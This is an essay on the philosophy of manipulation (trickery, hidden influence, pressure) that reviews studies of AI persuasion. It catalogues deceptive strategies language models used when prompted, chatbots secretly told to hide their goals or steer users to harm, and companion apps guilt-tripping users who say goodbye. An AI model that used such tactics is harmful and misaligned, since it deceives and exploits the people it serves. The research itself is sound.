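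On an objective standard, which Jason Hanna defends, the sincere racist can be a manipulator too, since his listeners end up with the same unfounded fear. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, strengthens the case for looking beyond the influencer's own beliefs. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student with elaborate condescension to make her afraid, because he thinks fear will remind her of her proper place. By the principal's own standard, he is improving her. Werner's more extreme character, Egon, believes other people are in their ideal state whenever their beliefs and feelings serve his interests. On Noggle's account, Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions without acting manipulatively.

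Werner also describes the reverse problem. Out of professional habit, the principal is sometimes more helpful to the student than he thinks appropriate. Because he believes she would be better off uneducated, teaching her properly seems to count as manipulation on Noggle's account. Noggle can answer this objection, though he has no comparable answer to the case of Egon. His account requires an intention to lead the target astray, and the principal is only acting out of habit.

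An objective standard also has problems. Two friends might think hard about an insult, agree that anger is the right response and encourage each other to feel it. If they are wrong, the standard implies that each has manipulated the other, which seems odd. There may also be no fact about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. In a 2018 paper, Noggle suggested using the influencer's standard to decide whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively, and an objective one for public policy, such as whether doctors should be allowed to nudge patients. Werner objects that this separates two uses of the word. The separation seems acceptable because the two uses serve different purposes. A regulator can find out whether a practice misleads patients without asking what each doctor believed, while someone deciding whether to forgive a friend needs to know what the friend was trying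 to do.

### Misleading people with true statements

The norm for attention explains how someone can trick people without telling them anything false. Noggle gives the example of charity appeals that raise money for a good cause but don't mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the organizers.

Too much information can have the same effect as too little. In a case that Barnhill bases on Goodin's work, a member of Congress gives a speech about a spending bill, full of acronyms and programmes that her audience has never heard of. Then she holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and says that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Her listeners are desperate to make sense of the speech, and she has given them a way to do so. Goodin also pointed out that a single word can imply a claim. When the United States renamed its War Department the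 Department of Defense, the new name implied that somebody was threatening the country, and people are less likely to question a claim that is only implied.

Selecting what to say cannot be a trick in itself, because every speaker has to do it. Noggle admits that there is no agreed procedure for deciding what is relevant, so a critic has to ask what the audience needed to know to make their decision. Donors to a charity, for example, would want to know how much of their money reaches the cause. On Noggle's standard, a fundraiser tricks them if she leaves this out because they would stop giving if they knew, but not if she leaves it out because she has never seen the accounts.

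Language models also use this kind of trickery. One model, arguing that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, cited a scientific study to claim that such meat cuts greenhouse gas emissions by 82% to 87%. It omitted that current technology cannot achieve such a cut. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, gives this example.

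### An experiment with deceptive AI arguments

Yeo and colleagues started with 3,360 persuasive messages, 840 from each of four model families: Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models were told to argue for a position and were free to use deception, so the messages do not show how often models deceive people unprompted. Human and AI coders looked for deceptive patterns, and no model analysed messages from its own family. Experts then reduced 79 candidate strategies to eight, keeping only those that involved falsifying, concealing or equivocating.

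| Strategy | What the message does |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or presents real data selectively |
| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises do not support |
| Topic manipulation | Avoids the issue, for example by attacking opponents or distorting their view |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the main claim vague and leaves the reader to disprove it |
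| Emotional manipulation | Appeals to feelings such as compassion or hope in place of argument |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on what most people think or have always done |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors to give a one-sided impression |
| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context |

To compare the strategies, Yeo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments of about 250 to 300 words. Of the 634 people they recruited online, 602 passed the attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of ten groups of about 60. Eight groups each read arguments using a single strategy, one read arguments combining three, and a control group read arguments relying only on facts. Each person read ten arguments, on topics where opinion was not very polarized, such as drone registration and self-driving cars. Half the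 arguments supported the reader's existing view and half opposed it. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after each argument.

The researchers counted any shift in the intended direction as a success. When the argument opposed the reader's view, information manipulation succeeded 69.7% of the time, uncertainty exploitation 57.3%, authority misuse 39.7% and topic manipulation 39.0%. When it supported the reader's view, each strategy succeeded 27% to 35% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since a reader who starts at 6 can move up only one point but down five.

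The comparison with the control group is more informative. Yeo and colleagues found that only two strategies, information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation, produced significantly larger shifts than the control, and only when the argument opposed the reader's view. Combining three strategies worked no better than using the strongest one alone. Invented or selected data beat honest facts, which is surprising because Hackenburg and colleagues had found no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. The difference may be that their models could make many claims over a whole conversation, while a short argument has room for only a few figures and so may gain more from invented ones.

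Readers who said they knew little about a topic shifted their views most in response to these two strategies. People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, resisted opposing arguments better than low scorers, especially arguments that used topic manipulation or framing. Trust in AI made no significant difference. The researchers also say that emotional manipulation and framing worked better on people who cared little about the topic, but the coefficients they report are positive, which would normally mean the opposite.

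Ten more people read the arguments while thinking aloud. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" to be true, but said the situation seemed possible without the numbers. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars, doubted an invented claim that electric cars would cut toxic pollutants by more than 90%, yet still moved to neutral. If this is typical, noticing a false detail may not undo its effect, because people keep the general picture it was meant to support.

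The messages may not have tricked everyone whose mind they changed. One reader, whose main concern about drones was hidden cameras, became more supportive of regulation after an argument that used uncertainty exploitation drew attention to collisions with aircraft. Collisions are a real danger and bear on whether drone pilots should have to register, so by Noggle's norm for attention, this reader may have ended up better informed. The experiment measured opinions only immediately after reading. It also tested each strategy with just ten arguments on each side, so some of the differences may reflect how persuasive those particular texts were.

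### Manipulation without a trick

Some manipulators hide nothing. Barnhill notes that Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and feel guilty anyway. She also discusses Joel Rudinow's case of a man whose wife tries to seduce him as he is about to leave for his weekly poker game. He accuses her of manipulating him into staying home, and she admits it at once. Noggle's norm for desires might cover this case if the husband stays while believing he has more reason to go, but it is a stretch to say that she has tricked him.

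Sulking is harder still to explain as trickery. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. Noggle argues that Hansel is playing on her sympathy to make her give his wishes more weight than they deserve. That may be true with a soft-hearted Gretel, but another Gretel might feel no sympathy, judge correctly that dinner with a sulking Hansel would be worse than Chinese food, and give in. She believes nothing false, her irritation is justified and she has thought about the right things, but Hansel has still manipulated her. Nagging and peer pressure can work the same way. Noggle has since argued that people who give in to such pressure do make a mistake, because they act against their better judgment, but this Gretel judged that it was better to give in.

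## Hiding the influence from the target

Gretel could see what Hansel was doing when he sulked, but many manipulators rely on the target not noticing. Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of the influence, its method, its source or its aim. It often accompanies trickery, since most tricks fail once the target spots them, but either can occur without the other. A diner who takes an apple because the cafeteria put the fruit at eye level may not know that the arrangement affected her, but she believes nothing false and has good reason to want an apple. Janice's guilt trip can be trickery without covertness, because her excessive guilt is a faulty emotion even if she saw how her father produced it.

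### The hidden influence view

Some philosophers think influence is manipulative because it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces an early version of this view to the political theorist Alan Ware, who in 1981 described manipulation as influence whose target does not know or understand how it is affecting her. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that one person manipulates another if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The best-known version comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". They meant influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily notice.

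A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive may count as hiding the influence under some of these versions but not others. The patient hears the words but probably doesn't notice that the phrasing sways her, so Ware's description fits. Strudler's condition holds only if the phrasing works because she doesn't understand framing effects, and would fail if she did. On the third version, it depends on how easily she could have found out about the influence.

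One attraction of the view is that it distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. As Jongepier and Klenk explain, persuaders and people who make threats both have to get others to see the reasons for doing something. A robber, for example, won't get the wallet if his victim doesn't realize he is being robbed. The view also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because people cannot reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

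But it may cover too much. Klenk objects that many ordinary decisions come from mental processes people are unaware of, and that these often seem legitimate. For example, a tourist might choose a restaurant because she has seen its name on a sign, without realizing that this was why. The owner who put up the sign has influenced her, but he has hardly manipulated her.

### Four things a manipulator can hide

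Klenk also points out that the view is of little use until its defenders specify what has to be hidden. It could be the influence itself, or its method, source or aim. Suppose a chatbot on a mattress shop's website truthfully tells a woman with a bad back that most customers with back pain choose a model called the Alba, and she buys one.

Whether the chatbot's influence was hidden from her depends on what she had asked. If she had asked only which sizes would fit her bed frame, and the chatbot slipped the remark about the Alba into its answer, she may not have noticed that it was recommending anything. This would be manipulation under every version of the hidden influence view. If she had asked which mattress to buy, she would have expected the answer to influence her, so the influence itself would not be hidden.

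The method might still be hidden. Perhaps the shop tried several replies and kept the one about other customers because it sold the most mattresses. The woman knows that the chatbot is recommending the Alba, but not that the mention of other customers is what persuades her. If hiding the method is enough to make influence manipulative, this is manipulation, but so is much ordinary conversation, since people seldom know which words changed their minds.

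She may also think she is talking to a human shop assistant. Klenk notes that if hiding the source were enough to make influence manipulative, any influence from generative AI would be manipulative unless someone declared where it came from. The chatbot would then be manipulating her even when it correctly advised her to air the mattress before using it.

Or the shop may be hiding its aim, which is to earn the commission the manufacturer pays on every Alba. The woman knows that shops want to sell things, but not why this shop wants to sell her this mattress. If the hidden aim is what makes the recommendation manipulative, a short note about the commission would make the same recommendation acceptable. A note on page nine of the terms and conditions would be a harder case, because it is unclear whether she could "easily" have become aware of it.

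### Hidden intentions

Of these four, the aim arguably matters most, because it affects how far the target should trust what she hears. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that a manipulator always pretends to have intentions other than the real ones. People who don't know a speaker's real aim may not consider whether to resist. Iago fits Belohrad's description, since Othello takes him for a friend. So does the man in Gorin's example who spent two months giving good advice to prepare for a lie.

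Nagging does not fit, since naggers are open about what they want. Gregory Whitfield offers a weaker version, which defines manipulation as trying to make someone want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks they already want, by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. This fits sulking quite well, since Hansel can always say that he is just tired. But a teenager who announces that he will keep asking for a new phone until his parents give in is still nagging them, even though he cannot plausibly deny his intentions.

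### Fresh cookies and tiresome cancellations

Klenk uses two examples to argue that manipulation can be completely open. In the first, a variant of Barnhill's house sale, an estate agent fills the house with the smell of fresh cookies and the buyers know why. In the second, a company makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up. The designer Harry Brignull, who catalogues such tricks, calls this a "roach motel", after a trap that cockroaches can enter but not leave.

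Jongepier and Klenk suggest a reasonable reply to the cookie example for defenders of the hidden influence view, which is that people can know in a detached way that someone is manipulating them, yet fail to know it in another sense while they are caught up in the experience. A buyer who smiles at the cookies on her way in may not notice, when she makes her offer an hour later, that their smell has made the kitchen feel like home. Defenders could also say that the agent only has to intend the influence to be hidden, whether or not the buyers see through it.

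Neither reply works for the subscription. A customer who gives up on the fourth page of questions knows who is obstructing her, how and why. The company doesn't need to hide any of this, because the effort is enough to stop her. Defenders could instead call the obstruction coercion, as Jongepier and Klenk suggest for guilt trips and other pressure tactics. But coercion leaves the target no reasonable alternative, and this customer could have cancelled if she had kept clicking. It seems better to accept that some manipulation is not hidden from its target.

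People also complain about manipulation they have seen through. Jongepier and Klenk mention the advertisements for camping gear that appear after someone watches a documentary about the outdoors. They argue that if manipulation were hidden by definition, it would be a mistake to call these advertisements manipulative, because the viewer can see what the advertiser is doing. This argument is weaker than the subscription example, because the viewer might be complaining about a failed attempt to manipulate her, just as people resent lies they didn't believe.

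Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation must be hidden, then exposing it ends it, and the obvious remedy is to teach people to notice it. He thinks this shifts some of the burden from manipulators to their victims, and that it would be better to regulate what manipulators do. This does not show that the view is false, and a defender could put the burden back on companies by requiring them to disclose their methods. But on this view, a company that clearly disclosed everything would no longer be manipulating anyone, even if its methods worked as well as before. Experiments with AI systems have tested how well such methods work after disclosure, and the results depend heavily on what people learn.

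### Disclosing the source

Disclosure rules for AI often concern the source of a message. The European Union's AI Act bans certain subliminal techniques and, since August 2026, has also required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Early research on labeling AI content gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment, people who were told that AI had written some advice thought the source was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

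Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in July 2024, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose almost exactly as much with the AI label as with no label. Older readers, however, responded less well to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

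The source was not obvious in this experiment. Among readers without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers who saw a label believed it, but it made little difference. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people may find such arguments credible whoever makes them. An AI source may even be an advantage. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing political views when they believed a message came from AI rather than another person.

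### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared disclosing the source of a message with disclosing its aim. Citing work on AI manipulation by Micah Carroll and colleagues, they argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose, which a source label does not reveal. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot used the most persuasive instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which were to rely on facts and evidence and conceal its goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label before and during the chat identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

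The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when people saw its instructions. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label added little information. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

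Disclosure cut the chatbot's influence by about half. On Strudler's test, that half was manipulative if it depended on the chatbot hiding its aim. But some of it may have been rational persuasion, because people who learn that someone is trying to persuade them may become too suspicious and discount good arguments along with bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment does not show which of these mattered.

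A vaguer warning can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short notice before they talked to a chatbot about politics. It said that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, but this was only about 2 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

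The general notice revealed nothing about the particular chatbot people were about to use. If it works about as well as naming the chatbot's position, then disclosure may protect people mainly by making them suspicious rather than by revealing a hidden fact. That would favor simple warnings, but it would fit poorly with the idea that revealing the aim corrects a specific gap in the target's knowledge. Orchinik and Rand found, however, that their warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

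Warnings about flattery seem to do less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and for some of them it added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But neither made them significantly less sure they were in the right, or more willing to apologize or put things right.

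The experiment could not rule out a small benefit from the warnings, but it supports Klenk's doubt that exposing an influence is enough to end it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings left those feelings intact. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users in general without thinking it is flattering them. A political argument is easier to resist after a warning, perhaps because the listener can look for what it leaves out, but someone who has just heard that they behaved well in a quarrel has less reason to look for omissions.

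### Exposing tactics during a conversation

A warning can also be much more specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics as a chatbot uses them. They define manipulation by AI as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. Their experiment therefore tests what happens when the influence loses its secrecy, which the hidden influence view treats as essential to manipulation.

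The researchers recruited 488 Americans, who chose a topic on which they wanted advice and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted the chat after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure in it as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and described the hidden incentive behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label tallied the manipulation.

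People in the ordinary chat moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those who used DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also had less faith in the chatbot's good intentions, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. They were less inclined to follow its advice too, though this difference was smaller.

The reduction is larger than in the other experiments, though the chatbots and topics differed too much for a direct comparison. Smith and colleagues revealed the influence, its methods and its aim together, so it is unclear which disclosure had the largest effect. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them may also have reported less change because they could guess what the researchers expected. Still, 40.5% of messages in the DISARM group showed no resistance, although some of these came before the first warning.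 People disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives.

An influence can be partly hidden when people notice it but don't know how it works. In early interviews with 12 people, the first version of the chatbot was so blatant that participants often recognized its intent without help, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. But one participant had sensed only that it "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said that the tags made this clearer.

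DISARM could identify the tactics only because it had access to the chatbot's private plan, in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. A tool for everyday use would have to work from the conversation alone. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels barely matched theirs. If experts looking for manipulation cannot reliably identify the tactics, ordinary users probably cannot either, which strengthens Klenk's case against leaving detection to the victims.

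### Eight weeks of covert argument

None of these experiments shows how much a chatbot could influence people in everyday use while keeping that influence hidden. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company could be more discreet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such hidden influence by building a chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it.

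After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, over the next eight weeks. It was to do so only in passing, when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

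The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that, for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to a 1-point shift in percentage support from the covert campaign and a 21-point shift from the conversation.

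The open conversation also contained far more persuasion, so the tenfold difference in effect can't be attributed to hiding alone. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject, despite a news story and suggested topics that the researchers added partway through to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people whom the covert arguments reached was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

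An earlier test on the same service suggests that rarity and brevity mattered more than secrecy. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to be favourable to social media with some people and balanced with others. They didn't disclose the slant, but participants knew the subject and discussed it properly. Those who got the favourable version became 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media, and 0.101 of this remained three weeks later. The topic was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a hidden aim can be quite effective when people know what the conversation is about.

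The covert campaign was not perfectly hidden either. Its targets were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say the service was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

On the hidden influence view, the covert campaign was manipulation and the open conversation apparently was not, though the conversation changed far more minds. This is coherent, because manipulation concerns how someone influences people, not how much. But the chatbot in the open conversation also concealed that it was arguing against whatever the participant already believed. Participants could see that it was trying to persuade them, but they may well have assumed that it was defending a view of its own. If a hidden aim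 is enough for manipulation, the open conversation may have been manipulative as well.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could detect it by repeating the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. A single user sees only her own conversations and has nothing to compare them with. Her ability to "easily become aware" of the influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum put it, may therefore depend more on whether anyone runs such audits and publishes the results than on how alert she is.

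## Pressure and emotional exploitation

Nagging works only because the target notices it. Like other kinds of pressure, it makes refusing unpleasant, and people often give in just to make it stop.

Pressure makes refusal unpleasant in different ways. Nagging wears out the target's patience, while peer pressure threatens her with the disapproval of a group. Emotional blackmail puts a relationship at stake, as when Irving warns Tonya that he will sulk or end their friendship. Recognising the pressure gives little protection, because a colleague's sulk is just as unpleasant when you know it is deliberate. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that warns people about manipulation by chatbots, users who recognise manipulative design still report that it influences them.

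Persistence alone is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who keeps giving a woman sound arguments about a decision that is not his to make, even after she has told him they are unwelcome. The entry classes this as excessive but not manipulative. That seems right as long as he still hopes to convince her. If he continues because he expects her to agree just to get some peace, he is using the arguments to nag her.

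### The displeased doctor and the scale of force

Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting her doctor. They attribute the doctor's control to role and authority, which explains why even slight displeasure can be enough to pressure her. A stranger who took offence at the same refusal would exert hardly any pressure.

Feinberg's spectrum of force places "compulsive pressure" and "coercive pressure" on either side of coercion, followed by manipulation and then persuasion. Feinberg drew the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere within the range of manipulation and persuasion, so some manipulation may count as forcing. But because the spectrum ranks influences only by their force, it cannot distinguish a guilt trip from a heartfelt plea that is just as hard to refuse.

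Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argued in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly aims to convince the target, in good faith, that the action fits her own assessment of the outcomes, and instead tries to get her agreement by deliberately putting pressure on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of her motivation. For example, a doctor manipulates a patient if he frowns because he knows she hates to disappoint people, but not if he simply fails to hide his disappointment.

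Kligman and Culver also distinguished manipulation from coercion. Pressure becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. By this test, a robber with a gun coerces his victim, but the doctor does not coerce his patient, even if this particular patient is too timid to refuse, because one could reasonably expect other patients to hold out. The test is fairly easy to apply, since nobody has to measure the patient's willpower, but it may seem harsh to timid people, who can feel that a frown leaves them no choice. Taken literally, it would also count the rich man's offer of a million dollars for a pair of shoes as coercion, since few rational people would say no. Limiting the test to penalties would avoid this.

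Claudia Mills reserved the word "manipulation" for influence that alters something inside the target, such as her beliefs or desires, rather than her circumstances. By that definition, Irving's threat to end his friendship with Tonya may not seem manipulative, because it changes her circumstances so that she can no longer do Y and keep him as a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that the threat tampers with Tonya's mind at least as directly as Iago tampers with Othello's when he leaves the handkerchief for Cassio. Mills's distinction is hard to apply here because the circumstance Irving changes is his own attitude towards Tonya.

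### Rudinow's supposed weakness

Much pressure is not manipulative. A tenant who tells her landlord she will move out unless he repairs the boiler puts pressure on him, but she is only bargaining. In 1978 Joel Rudinow tried to explain the difference. He started with the idea that people manipulate by deception, by pressure or by playing on a "supposed weakness" of the target. He then concluded that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

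This gives the right answer in the tenant's case, since wanting to be paid rent is not a weakness. It also explains why people are often best at manipulating those they know well. Mike, for example, knows that his daughter Janice hates to worry her parents.

The word "supposed" means that the influencer only has to believe in the weakness. If Hansel sulks because he thinks Gretel is too soft-hearted to hold out, he is trying to manipulate her, even if she is unsentimental and gives in only to have a bearable dinner. But if he knows she is unsentimental and sulks only to make Lebanese food not worth the trouble, he is no more manipulative than the tenant on Rudinow's condition. One could accept this and call the sulk crude bargaining. Hansel still differs from the tenant, who is asking for a repair that the landlord owes her. It was Gretel's turn to choose, and he is making it unpleasant for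 her to use a choice that was already hers. The objection to this sulk is that he has no claim to what he is demanding, and it does not depend on any weakness in Gretel.

The requirement that the target be unable to resist is also too strict. The doctor's patient could have refused the drug, and most people who give in to nagging could have held out. Even if pressure only has to be hard to resist, we still need to know what counts as a weakness. Concern for one's parents is a virtue, and it is sensible to want to get on with one's doctor. If every exploitable motive were a weakness, the landlord's interest in his rent would be one too. It seems better to define a weakness as a tendency to give something more weight than it deserves, or to act against one's better judgement, as Noggle now thinks people under pressure do. Janice's weakness would then be that she lets her parents' worry settle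 a question she should settle herself.

### Fitting and exploitative appeals to emotion

A good initial test of an emotional appeal is whether the emotion suits the facts. The smoker's fear of lung disease does, but Janice's guilt about her holiday does not. This test is not enough to judge pressure, because someone can create the facts that the emotion suits. If Irving really will end the friendship, Tonya's fear of losing it suits the facts.

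Whether a warning is a form of pressure depends partly on who created the consequence it describes. A doctor who warns a patient that her blood pressure will rise if she stops taking her pills is describing a danger that exists whatever he says, but if he lets her know that he will be cross, he is adding a consequence of his own. A friend who tells someone that others will disapprove of her choice may only be informing her, while someone who organises the disapproval is putting pressure on her. Someone who exaggerates the disapproval is also using trickery.

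*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes this idea in an early definition of manipulation by language models. The paper lists pressure as one of three routes to manipulation and describes it as facing "a cost from the agent" for not doing what the agent says. One example is a system that threatens to stop talking to someone. Under this definition, a chatbot that truthfully warns a user about a late fee is not pressuring him, because someone else imposes the fee.

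People can also put pressure on one another innocently. Someone whose friend keeps cancelling on her will be hurt, and it is honest of her to say so, even though this makes it harder for the friend to cancel again. She would be hurt even if it changed nothing, whereas Hansel sulks to get Chinese food. What people may demand of each other also depends on their relationship. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship, which vary. A husband may reasonably say that he would be miserable if his wife took a job abroad, but it would be strange for her dentist to say the same.

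The same words can also put more pressure on some people than on others. A threat to end a friendship is worse for someone who has only one friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that people in financial, social or emotional desperation may be especially vulnerable to threats that would make a bad situation worse. Some tactics create the vulnerability they rely on. "Negging" means making someone feel bad about herself, which can leave her more open to the next attempt to manipulate her.

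An appeal to a vulnerable person becomes exploitation when the speaker chooses the appeal, or its timing, because the target is in no state to resist. Vulnerability alone is not enough, since a frightened patient still needs to hear about the risks of an operation. Sometimes the vulnerable person is the one manipulating. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women who could not pursue their aims openly, and Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes it as a low-key way for prisoners to fight back. Such circumstances may excuse the conduct, but they do not show that it wasn't manipulation.

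### Six ways to resist a goodbye

Companion apps let users talk with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. Many of these apps earn more the longer people stay, so a user's goodbye is an opportune moment for the app to apply pressure. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was over half among the most engaged users.

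The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a character and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. Because the users were simulated and the chats short, the audit shows how these apps responded to newcomers but not to people who had used them for months.

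De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to send a ready-made goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of the five tactics, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed after the goodbye | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
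|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell (comparison) | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Premature exit | Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | Pleads that the companion needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
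| Restraint | Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the polite farewell did. The paper reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but from a very low base, since people who received the polite farewell sent almost no further messages. Even the most effective tactic kept people chatting for only about a minute and a half.

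Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people sent short retorts and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the differences in the table because it relies on how people remembered feeling, and the researchers did not vary the emotions directly.

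The result for guilt is surprising, because "I exist solely for you" sounds like an obvious guilt trip. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted beforehand that guilt would matter, since it usually depends on a close relationship and the participants had only just met Jessie. But politeness may have made it harder to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. People repeated that they were going in about 75% of them and answered politely in 43%. After the plea that Jessie needed them, 54% were polite, and one participant answered further pleas with "You have been more than enough." The researchers did not test whether politeness explained how long people stayed.

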